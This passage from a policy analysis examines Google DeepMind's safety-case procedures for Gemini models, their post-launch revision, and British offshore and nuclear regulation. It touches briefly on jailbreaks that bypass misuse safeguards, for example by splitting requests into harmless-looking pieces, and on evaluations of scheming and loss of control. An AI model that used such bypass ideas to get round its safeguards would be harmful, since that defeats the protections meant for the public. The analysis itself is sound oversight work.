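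This condition will rarely apply. If the reviewers accept a safety case, they have found the risk sufficiently mitigated, so there is nothing to report. If they reject it, Google can keep the model inside the company and conclude that the public is not in danger. The promise would matter mostly if someone stole the weights or the safeguards failed after release. Even then, Google has only stated an aim, without setting a deadline or naming an authority. Anthropic's version 2.2, as quoted by METR, had a simpler trigger. The company would notify a US government entity whenever a model needed more than the ordinary level of protection, whether or not the extra safeguards were working.

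The law now requires some disclosure regardless of these promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Neither set of rules requires developers to have a regulator accept the safety case before release, a requirement that exists in some other industries.

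California's duty to comply may still give Google's approval rule some legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that explains how OpenAI meets these laws, while Google appears to rely on its existing framework. If so, releasing a model at a CCL without the governance function's agreement could break the law. A regulator would find a violation hard to prove while nobody outside Google knows what the governance function is.

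### Should a company approve its own safety case?

Internal reviewers have better access than anyone else. They can examine the model, the unpublished safeguards and the records of earlier misuse. Some of this material would help attackers if it leaked. Internal reviewers also know how the parts of the system work together, which matters when a safety case depends on a filter catching what the model's training misses. If a new jailbreak appears a week before launch, they can ask for a revised case and read it within days.

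Outside reviewers can have these advantages too. OpenAI's embedded assessors work on site in a secure environment, so a company can show outsiders sensitive material without letting it leave the building. Outsiders can also add expertise, such as governments' knowledge of attackers. Speed is the best of the three arguments, because outsiders need time to learn a system and could not follow every update. But few launches should involve a model that has newly reached a CCL, and outside reviewers could work alongside the internal ones instead of after them.

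The conflict of interest is harder to address. Google gains from a launch, and its reviewers know that their colleagues want approval. Even when acting in good faith, they can slightly favor approval in every review.

Competition adds to the pressure. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness there, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may have been right, since faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but outsiders couldn't tell without seeing which checks the company had dropped.

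One argument for internal review is that Google has its own reasons to be careful, because a catastrophe that investigators could trace to a Gemini model would ruin the company too. The argument is much weaker if several companies' models offer the same help and nobody can establish which one the attacker used.

Outside reviewers have conflicts of interest too. The company usually chooses them and controls their access, and it may not invite back a reviewer who is too critical. Rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods, such as those OpenAI has for its assessors, reduce this problem but don't remove it. Public standards could do more, and OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

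Google could therefore reasonably keep the decision for itself and let outsiders examine the safety case before it decides. But the arguments for internal review do not justify secrecy about who the reviewers are. Google could name the approving body, keep its members out of the product teams' chain of command and report whether they agreed, all without losing access, expertise or speed. It might want to protect individual reviewers from lobbying or harassment, but it can name a council without exposing its members, as Google DeepMind did with three councils in February 2025.

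## How safety cases are revisited after launch

The governance function accepts a safety case based on pre-launch evidence, some of which goes out of date while the model is in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen once certified. AI developers keep retraining their models, updating the data and adding tools, and each change can invalidate earlier test results.

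### Why an approved argument can stop being true

The safeguards may prove weaker than expected once the public can attack them. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find a new jailbreak need not be dangerous themselves. A hobbyist can publish one for fun, and a novice attacker can then copy it.

A model can also become more dangerous even if its weights don't change. Lee and colleagues note that prompts, tools and the surrounding workflow strongly affect how a model behaves. Google's staff add scaffolding in their tests for this reason, but they can only use scaffolding they have or can think of at the time.

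A model's users may also change. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders and said that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). A safety argument that relies on this vetting would not support the wider release. Version 3.1 of the framework covers a step like this because the reviewers judge each proposed deployment. It is less clear what happens if a public model gradually attracts a different kind of user, since Google then proposes no new deployment. Stronger later versions of a model go through the capability checks described earlier.

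Finally, the threat can change. Clymer and colleagues mention that the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may get easier. If a supplier starts selling a component that attackers used to have to make themselves, the same answer from the model becomes more dangerous, and no test of the model would reveal this. New evidence can also strengthen a claim under some of the methods that *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys, so a company could use an update to justify relaxing its safeguards.

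### From "will be updated" to "may be updated"

Google DeepMind has rewritten the rule on updates twice.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case after launch | "Will be updated" | "May be updated" | "May be updated" |
| Basis for the update | Red-teaming and revised threat models | Post-market monitoring | Post-market monitoring, including information about incidents |
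| Who reviews the update | Not stated | The governance function, if the update is material | The same |
| Periodic review | Of all mitigations applied | None stated | Of residual risk, only at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |

On one reading, the duty to update the safety case has become weaker. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it would update the safety case, and now it says only that it may. It also no longer names red-teaming as a basis for updates. Monitoring is a poor substitute for red-teaming because it mostly detects attacks that Google already knows how to recognize, while a red team looks for others. Google also dropped the periodic review of mitigations, which was supposed to draw on misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and new threat analysis. The reference to incidents in version 3.1 therefore restores part of that review.

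The other reading is that Google has better targeted the duty to update safety cases. Version 2.0 gave no date or trigger for the update, so a trivial revision after two years would have satisfied it. The heading referred to a "post-deployment review", but the text did not name a reviewer, and the staff who wrote the safety case could have revised it without showing it to anyone. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required staff to send material updates to the body that approves safety cases. It also linked updates to what happens when people use the model, which is better evidence than testing. The glossary does not define "post-market monitoring", which could be read broadly to include continued red-teaming.

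The governance function receives only material updates to a safety case, as the second reading suggests, and staff don't have to update it at all, as the first suggests. Google could have kept version 2.0's statement that safety cases "will" be updated and added the review from version 3.0, since the two don't conflict.

Google DeepMind says the whole process is designed to keep residual risk at acceptable levels and to detect "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment". Staff who ignored a serious finding would be acting against that purpose, but the purpose doesn't specify when a model must be reassessed. Oddly, Google promises periodic reassessment for a model at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, where the harm in question is significant, but not for a model at the CBRN CCL, where it is severe.

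### A bypass one month after launch

Suppose Google has publicly released a model at the CBRN CCL with an approved safety case. Thirty days later, a researcher reports a way of phrasing requests that gets past every safeguard and produces nearly complete answers.

Version 3.1 allows Google's staff to update the safeguards and does not require them to wait for the governance function. They could immediately confirm the report, block the technique and suspend the accounts that used it. But Version 3.1 sets no deadline for these steps. It also does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether a demonstration that harmed nobody counts as one.

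Next, staff have to decide whether the safety case still holds, which depends on how they wrote it. If they argued that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards, as in Google DeepMind's own example, the bypass contradicts the argument. But if they argued that attackers will sometimes succeed and that Google will close each hole within a week, and Google closes this one in three days, the bypass fits the argument and staff can reasonably leave the case unchanged. Reviewers would do well to ask before launch what kind of finding would prove the case wrong.

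If staff make a material revision to the safety case, they must submit it to the governance function. This is the only compulsory step in the sequence. Google DeepMind does not define a material update or say who decides whether an update is one, so the staff who wrote the revision probably decide. The glossary defines a "material capability increase" as a gain that could materially undermine the reasons for accepting a model's risk. By the same standard, a bypass that defeats every safeguard is material even after Google has patched it, because the tests before launch missed it. But staff could look only at the risk that remains after the patch, find it unchanged and submit nothing. A severity scale would help, and Google may already have the basis for one, since Google DeepMind evaluates the severity of jailbreaks in its Argon report.

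The missing deadlines matter because a total failure of the safeguards does harm quickly. In the earlier invented example of acceptable risk, a protected model led to 0.1 attacks a year and an unprotected one to 2. One month without working safeguards would lead to about 0.17 expected attacks, as many as 20 months of normal operation. Attackers would also keep the answers they already had after the safeguards were patched. This calculation assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, as does Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a sudden jailbreak, but a widely publicized jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

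They suggest that developers hold drills before launch to find out whether they can respond within their time limit. They call their own one-month limit arbitrary, but Google DeepMind has not published a limit.

Version 3.1 does not say whether the model stays available while the governance function considers the revised case. The review "might result in updates" to the residual risk assessment or the safety case, but Google DeepMind does not say what happens if the reviewers conclude that the risk is no longer acceptable.

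### Holds and withdrawal

After version 2.0, Google dropped the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold. The loss is smaller than it looks because the sentence allowed Google to pause but did not require it to. The sentence was also about response plans for models that had crossed an alert threshold, so it only loosely applied to a model whose approved safeguards failed after launch.

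The nearest equivalent in version 3.1 is the general test for accepting risk, under which Google must assess that the safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable. Once a bypass makes that assessment untrue, Google arguably has to stop offering the model until it fixes the problem. One can also argue the opposite, because the glossary describes external deployments as "model releases", and a release is a single event that the governance function has already approved.

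The first argument fits Google DeepMind's aim of keeping the risk acceptable over time and is the better reading of the text as a whole. But an implied duty is weak protection when the company is earning money from a product and interprets the rule itself.

Withdrawing a model can also harm businesses that have built products on it. Google has milder options, such as blocking a whole topic, requiring identity checks or limiting access to known customers for a while. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer first tries to repair the safeguards and restricts access only in an extreme case. It commits to this in writing and cites the commitment as evidence, so breaking it would also undermine the developer's own argument. Google's reviewers could require the same commitment for an individual model without changing the framework, though it would not work for a model with open weights.

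### Changes to Gemini models already in use

Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a safeguard that uses probes, small classifiers that analyze a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers trained them to detect requests for help with cyber attacks and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

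This is evidence that Google improves the safeguards on its products, but not that it does so because of monitoring. The researchers attribute the deployment to their own findings, not to an incident or a pattern in the usage data. The Argon report has a section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement, so Google presents monitoring as part of that model's protection.

Outsiders would have trouble recognizing a change that came from monitoring, because Google DeepMind has not promised in its framework to publish updated safety cases or to say when it reopens one. Publishing the details of a patch might help attackers, but simply announcing that the governance function had reviewed a model again would not.

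### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Researchers have proposed updating safety cases continuously rather than occasionally. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine learning in safety-relevant systems, describes the general idea as monitoring a system in operation, looking for weaknesses in the safety argument, and updating the argument as the system or its environment changes.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues, is the main proposal for advanced AI models. Lee and colleagues describe a partly automated management system that helps staff revise the safety case over time. It links the safety case's claims to the AI system's current state through "Checkable Safety Arguments", and to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for a cyber safety case.

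Suppose a safety case includes the claim that attackers need at least 100 hours to get past the safeguards. The indicator could be the shortest time a permanent red team has taken to do so. If a red-teamer succeeds after 40 hours, the system marks the claim as unsupported, along with every broader claim that depends on it. Staff can then see which parts of the argument need repair.

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for models that change often. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support this claim, the developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version did not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, that the indicators stayed within preset limits, and that somebody approved the revised case.

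A comparison between versions can miss a real decline in the safeguards. If 4 of 200 attempts get past the old safeguards and 8 of 200 get past the new ones, the difference is not statistically significant, although the failure rate may have doubled. A series of such updates could weaken the safeguards considerably without any single comparison showing a significant difference.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends a written plan that specifies which checks run continuously, which run periodically and which follow a particular event. Google DeepMind has not committed to periodic checks of the safety case for a model at a CCL. Continuous checks are already used in medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. When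 performance drops, clinical administrators can review the imaging cases and feed the results back into the monitoring.

All of this is harder for a general-purpose model. Lee and colleagues warn that live data could overwhelm the people who maintain the case, that revising an argument automatically is computationally complex, and that the field lacks common standards and tools. *CUBICS* adds that monitors usually report only whether a system has broken a limit, not how likely a failure has become. In the example, Google would learn that 100 hours was wrong, but not whether the expected number of attacks had risen slightly or twentyfold. Experts would still have to review the threat regularly, because indicators miss whatever nobody thought to measure, such as the supplier that starts selling a dangerous component.

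Google could adopt the most useful part without automation by writing the limits and the responses into the safety case before launch. For example, it might commit to submitting a revised case within a week if anyone gets past the safeguards in under 100 hours, and to blocking the affected topics until the governance function decides. Staff would then not have to judge during an incident whether an update was material. Constant red-teaming may also become cheaper. The researchers who built the Gemini probes report early success in automating part of it with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to improve algorithms.

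## How the procedure has been applied to Gemini models

Google has disclosed safety cases for the release of two models, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Its staff had not concluded that either model had reached a critical capability level (CCL), but they could not rule it out. Read literally, the framework requires a safety case only after a finding that a model has reached a CCL, so Google did more than its rules require.

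The table covers the two areas in which Google's most capable models have come closest to a CCL.

| Model | CBRN | Cyber attacks | Safety case for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Below the alert threshold | First model to cross the alert threshold | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert threshold crossed; CCL undecided, later ruled out | Alert threshold crossed | Yes, for CBRN |
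| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below a redefined alert threshold | Alert threshold crossed | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold crossed | None mentioned |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September and October 2026) | CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out | Yes, for both |

TCLs have existed only since April 2026, so of these five models only Argon has a TCL assessment.

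### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks in 2025. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, called for a response plan after this result but not a safety case.

Outsiders had to wait for the details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised only one full technical report per model family. According to Fortune, an AI governance expert warned on X that this might leave fine-tuned versions without their own published results, even though they can behave very differently from the original model.

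The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, rated the CBRN reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus a high rating, with more than ten evaluations reported, and found no CBRN reporting for DeepSeek R1.

In the same period, Google DeepMind published its inability case about scheming in a research paper. It was, strictly speaking, the company's first public safety case, but it did not concern misuse, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* left open whether any release had depended on it. Google later used the tests from the research paper when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro for release.

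### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the first release with a safety case

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had already tested.

For CBRN, the testers used three main methods. Multiple-choice questions measured knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process. Other experts questioned the model at length to see whether it had reached the CCL. The internal open-ended questions did not cover chemistry, which Google left to external testers.

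The model gave detailed technical answers and real help with some stages of some routes to harm. Google judged that the model had reached the alert threshold and said further study was needed to determine whether it had reached the CCL. Google released the model with extra safeguards that, "based on an internal safety case", addressed the risks it had identified. This is the earliest known mention of a safety case in connection with a Gemini release.

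Google DeepMind said this protection consisted of threat modelling, interventions to stop dangerous answers, tiered monitoring of use, action against abusive accounts, and red-teaming of the safeguards. It withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. It also said that its security already met the level it then recommended for the CCL, so both the safeguards and the security measures in the framework were in place before the finding was final.

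The card is unusually direct in stating that the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed data from the assurance evaluations "and made release decisions". This is stronger than Google's statement to the OECD that the council's decisions "inform" releases, and it is the best evidence that the council makes the final decision. But the passage does not mention the safety case, so the council may have reviewed it or may have relied on a judgement someone else had already made.

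Three months later, Google announced that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL, so the company had written a safety case for a model that didn't need one. That was a minor mistake compared with releasing a model without a reviewed safety case and discovering afterwards that it was dangerous.

### Gemini 3 Pro and a threshold that moved

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL) and was acceptable for deployment. According to the report, Google includes a safety margin in its decisions to account for the limits of its tests and threat models. If the evidence cannot show that a model is below a CCL, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and will "mitigate accordingly".

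This partly fills the gap in the framework's text on inconclusive assessments. It commits Google to safeguards in such cases, though not explicitly to a safety case or to the governance function's approval. Google did write safety cases for both models it is known to have placed in this category.

**CBRN.** Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, even though it was newer and generally stronger. It did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, and about equally well on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. The results seem to differ mainly because Google had changed the definition of the CCL in between.

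| | Definition of the first CBRN level |
|---|---|
| Used for Deep Think (version 2.0) | Significant help to a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Used for Gemini 3 Pro (version 3.0) | Help to low to medium resourced actors in reference scenarios, leading to additional expected harm at severe scale |

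Google calls the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm. This is arguably right, because a model can know a great deal of biology and still save an attacker only a few hours of searching. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro is mostly consistent with this. Experts who compared its answers with what they could find on the web found that it did little more than save time. External testers of chemical and biological risks found that people with less technical training gained very little from the model and were sometimes worse off. Other testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second lowest of four grades, and judged the answers too incomplete to help significantly.

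Google also considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from either AI models or only the internet. Such a trial measures much more directly than a written test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. However, this one used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results were only indirect evidence about a stronger model.

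The model, the tests and the threshold all changed within a few months, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement in Google's verdict came from better evidence and how much from the threshold's new definition. Google could have separated the two by scoring both models against both definitions.

For cyber attacks, Google kept checking models against the alert threshold and added harder tests. Its older set of challenges covered single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold. The comparison is not exact, because a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro had better tools and 75 attempts per challenge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100.

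The newer set consisted of 13 simulated attacks that the model had to carry out from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

It is reasonable to give more weight to the realistic tests, but the CCL concerns help to attackers, and a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still make one much cheaper for a skilled person. Google staff examined this effect by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years and asking experts what each stage had cost and how far AI might reduce that cost. The report gives test scores for Gemini 3 Pro but not the resulting cost estimates, so readers cannot see how Google got from the scores to its conclusion.

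External testers and Google's own CBRN testers mostly tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google then checked that the final version was not materially more capable and ran a few more CBRN tests as a precaution. The conclusions about the released model therefore depend on that lighter check.

Although the model had not reached any CCL, Google kept its CBRN and cyber safeguards on. It judged that the cyber safeguards would "substantially reduce the risk posed" and wrote that internal and external red teams tested them continually, but it published no success rates. Google had named an approver for Deep Think but did not name one for this model, whose launch decision went through "Google's internal decision making processes".

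### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to the summer of 2026

Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro and gave it another full evaluation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model was better at cyber attacks than its predecessor but still between the alert threshold and the CCL. The model's Deep Think mode uses more computing power on each answer. Once the testers accounted for the cost of that computing power, the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

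The results for AI research are harder to interpret. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the model scored 1.27 on a scale based on human solutions, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind still placed the average below the alert threshold but did not say what score would have crossed it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the safety buffer was left.

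There were no further Pro models before Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's published cards, shows four new models in Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line, between May and September 2026.

In July, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported on a new programme against biological threats. In the article, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google had not yet reached a critical capability level, and that if it reached one without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". Google announced Argon eleven weeks later.

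### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, as a system for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that vetted cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program got access first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

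On the day of the wider release, Google also updated the model card and published a separate safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The full *Safety & Security Report* is dated October 2026, so outsiders could first see the full evidence around the time of the wider release, after Google had announced the restricted one.

Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological threats and cyber attacks, and that it had developed safety cases for both. This was the first time Google had made such a statement about two areas at once, and the first time it had made one about cyber attacks, where three earlier flagships and Deep Think had each reached only the alert threshold or just above it. It was also the first known use of safety cases under version 3.1.

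The US government also reviewed Argon, under a voluntary arrangement. In July, Owen Larter, who leads Google DeepMind's frontier AI policy, had told Axios that he hoped the Trump administration's work on pre-deployment testing would lead to a "durable framework". For now, such a review can inform Google's decision but does not replace it. Version 3.1 does not require a government's agreement for the governance function's approval.

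### The evidence on cyber attacks

Argon completed all 12 simulated attack scenarios in Google's tests, while the previous generation completed 5, so Google could no longer rule out that Argon had reached the CCL. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had failed all 13 full attacks in Google's newer set of challenges, although the two results may come from different tests.

A perfect score shows that the model is at least as capable as the test can detect, but not how much more capable it might be. Google needs harder scenarios to measure how near Argon is to the next level of danger, or to compare it with a successor. The older challenges became limited in the same way when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them.

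Google could still use an inability argument for Gemini 3 Pro, but Argon's score rules that argument out, so Argon's cyber safety case has to rest on its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's report presents two kinds of evidence for the safeguards. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond to the range of requests they are meant to catch. Robustness tests check whether they still work when someone deliberately tries to get around them. A filter can do well on coverage but badly on robustness. For example, it might recognize every ordinary request for malicious code but fail when a user divides the request into harmless-looking pieces.

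Cyber safeguards have a further problem, which biological ones share only partly, because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software often asks the same questions as an attacker. Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards therefore permitted educational and defensive requests as long as the answer gave little practical help with an attack on a specific target. Argon's trusted access programme also lets Google give stronger help to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The safety case for the general public can then assume stricter filters, and defenders with a real need do not have to show in their prompts that they are honest.

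### The evidence on biological threats

For biology, Google combined expert red-teaming with tests of the safeguards. The Google DeepMind report separates the assessment of what Argon can do, which has its own threat models and external testing, from the assessment of whether the safeguards prevent people from using those capabilities. Otherwise, a refusal during a capability test could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Google had tested Deep Think's capabilities without the safeguards for the same reason.

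External jailbreak testers unlocked fewer than 1 per cent of the biological sub-tasks. This is the most informative published figure about the safeguards, since outsiders produced it by attacking them. It does not by itself show how much an attacker could achieve, because that depends on how the successes were distributed.

Suppose a weapon requires help with 30 sub-tasks and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting help with each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 26 per cent chance of getting help with at least one, a 4 per cent chance with two or more, and practically no chance with all 30. If instead one attacker in a hundred finds a universal jailbreak that unlocks every sub-task, the average chance per sub-task is still 1 per cent, but that attacker gets help with all 30.

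Clymer and colleagues would also want to know how many hours the testers spent. A result of 1 per cent after a month of skilled work is much stronger evidence than the same result after an afternoon. A safety case should state the hours spent, the testers' experience and how many answers would be of practical help in an attack. Google DeepMind has a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could supply some of this information.

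The tests are slightly uneven in scope, since the coverage tests are for CBRN threats as a whole but the section on robustness is headed "Chemical & Biological Harm". There may be a good reason to concentrate on chemical and biological threats, because a nuclear weapon needs materials that are very hard to obtain. Still, the CCL covers all four threats, so the safety case would have to include a justification for accepting weaker evidence on radiological and nuclear threats.

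### Argon's other thresholds

Google also assessed harmful manipulation, ML R&D and loss of control. For ML R&D, the model did not reach the lower CCL because it did not produce significant end-to-end acceleration. The Google DeepMind report assesses the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL and, more broadly, the risk that people could lose control of the model.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* had criticized that TCL a few months earlier as notably vague, because it was unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it. Argon's report identifies those evaluations for one model, but the TCL's definition has not changed, and Google could use different tests for the next model.

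### What outsiders can check

Google has published much more about Argon than about its earlier models. The Argon report is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think's model card has a few paragraphs about CBRN safeguards. However, a long report can include most of the evidence for a safety case but leave out the safety case itself.

| Element of a safety case | What Google has disclosed | What outsiders can do with it |
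|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models and, for Argon, the two stages of release | See which users each stage covered |
| Top claim | For Deep Think, that the safeguards address the identified risks | Little, without a stated limit on the remaining risk |
| Evidence of danger | Test results and expert conclusions | Compare models, if the tests and definitions stay the same |
| Evidence for the safeguards | For Argon, coverage and robustness tests | Judge the results, and try to break the public safeguards themselves |
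| Assumptions | For Argon, a section of "key assumptions" about loss of control | Challenge those assumptions |
| Approval | For Deep Think, release decisions by a named council; for Gemini 3 Pro, unnamed internal processes | Identify a likely approver, but not the reasons |
| The case itself | Described as "internal" for Deep Think | Nothing |

No section on misuse or loss of control in Argon's report is titled "safety case". The loss of control assessment comes closest in form. It has separate parts for scope, main findings, details and key assumptions, which are nearly the components that Buhl and colleagues recommend. The sections on misuse safeguards have headings for coverage, robustness and a conclusion, but not for assumptions, although misuse is the area where Google said it needed safety cases.

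The gaps in the reasoning matter more than the lack of a title. Readers can learn that testers unlocked under 1 per cent of the biological sub-tasks, but to check a safety case they would also need to know why this result implies an acceptable increase in the likelihood of an attack. The framework does not define an acceptable increase, so test data cannot show whether Argon met the standard.

Google DeepMind's safety page overstates what the company published about Gemini 3 Pro. The page tells visitors that they can see "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports, with summaries in the model cards. The Gemini 3 Pro report gave only a preliminary total for the new cyber challenges, which Google hoped to expand on later, and described the safeguards without saying how often they failed.

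The company has a better argument for withholding detailed threat models and lists of the requests that got past a filter, because these would help attackers. That argument does not apply to the top claim, the main assumptions or the reviewers' confidence. The published safety case on scheming shows that Google can disclose an argument's structure. Its outside reviewers found it unusually explicit about how the argument worked and what might defeat it, and this openness allowed them to identify its weak points.

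Google DeepMind's list of model cards does not yet include Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which became widely available on 10 November 2026. The newest card is dated 5 November. If Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, it would need strong new evidence to rule this out for Carbon, a stronger model, so the release should have involved either a new safety case or an explanation of why Argon's still applied.

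## How other industries use safety cases

Google did not need anyone outside the company to accept the safety cases for Gemini 4 Argon before releasing it. In British offshore oil and nuclear power, a company must satisfy a government regulator before operating. Armed forces and self-driving car developers also write safety cases, but they often approve them internally, as Google does.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

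Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations, as Vielvoye (1990) reported.

The energy secretary told Parliament that Cullen had traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management (Hansard, 1990). Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the crew lacked training for a major emergency. More of the men in the living quarters might have survived if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

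Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. Occidental had paid a fine after an earlier accident in which its permit system for maintenance work failed. Investigators later identified possible failings in the same system as part of the cause of the disaster. Cullen concluded that the inspection system focused too little on how the company managed safety.

Cullen's main recommendation was that operators should write a safety case for each installation, and that a new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Goals would replace most of the detailed rules, and operators would choose how to meet those goals. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, although he had found no evidence that the department put production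 before safety.

The government accepted all of this and made the rule law in 1992. Since 30 November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation on the British continental shelf without an accepted safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a new production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences of each, and taken or planned suitable measures against them. The operator must also show that its management system is adequate, a point the inspectors had neglected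 on Piper Alpha.

After the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. A revision that materially changes the case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can order a revision, and if it rejects what the operator submits, it can suspend the whole safety case, in which case the installation must stop operating.

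Each operator must also have an independent "verifier" examine the parts of the installation that could cause a major accident or are meant to prevent one. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for, and the operator has to record any reservations they express about the plan for these checks. Verifiers mainly inspect the equipment and its documents, while the regulator judges the safety case's argument.

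### Nuclear power

British nuclear sites need a licence, and its standard conditions require the operator to produce safety cases and review them, usually every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes its approach as a non-prescriptive "permissioning regime", in which the operator has to justify an activity before receiving permission for it.

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, adds another check in its international rules, *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities*. The operator documents the safety assessment and has it independently verified before submitting it to the regulator.

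ONR's inspectors also have numerical targets for accidents, which cover how often faults occur, how much radiation people receive, and the risk to workers and the public. Most have two values: a Basic Safety Level that a plant should at least meet, and a much stricter Basic Safety Objective. Once a plant meets the objective, inspectors normally have little reason to ask for more.

British inspectors called the level the Basic Safety Limit until they renamed it in the 2000s. According to *The new safety assessment principles*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, all the numerical criteria except legal limits became targets that operators must meet as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors use the numbers to guide their judgement, not to replace it, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues propose for AI. The British example shows that a regulator can publish numerical criteria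 without deciding every case by them.

If an operator breaks the rules, ONR responds in proportion to the seriousness of the breach. The inspector analyses the risk, identifies the standard the operator should have met, sets a baseline level of enforcement, and then adjusts it for the operator's conduct and wider considerations (ONR, 2019).

### As low as reasonably practicable

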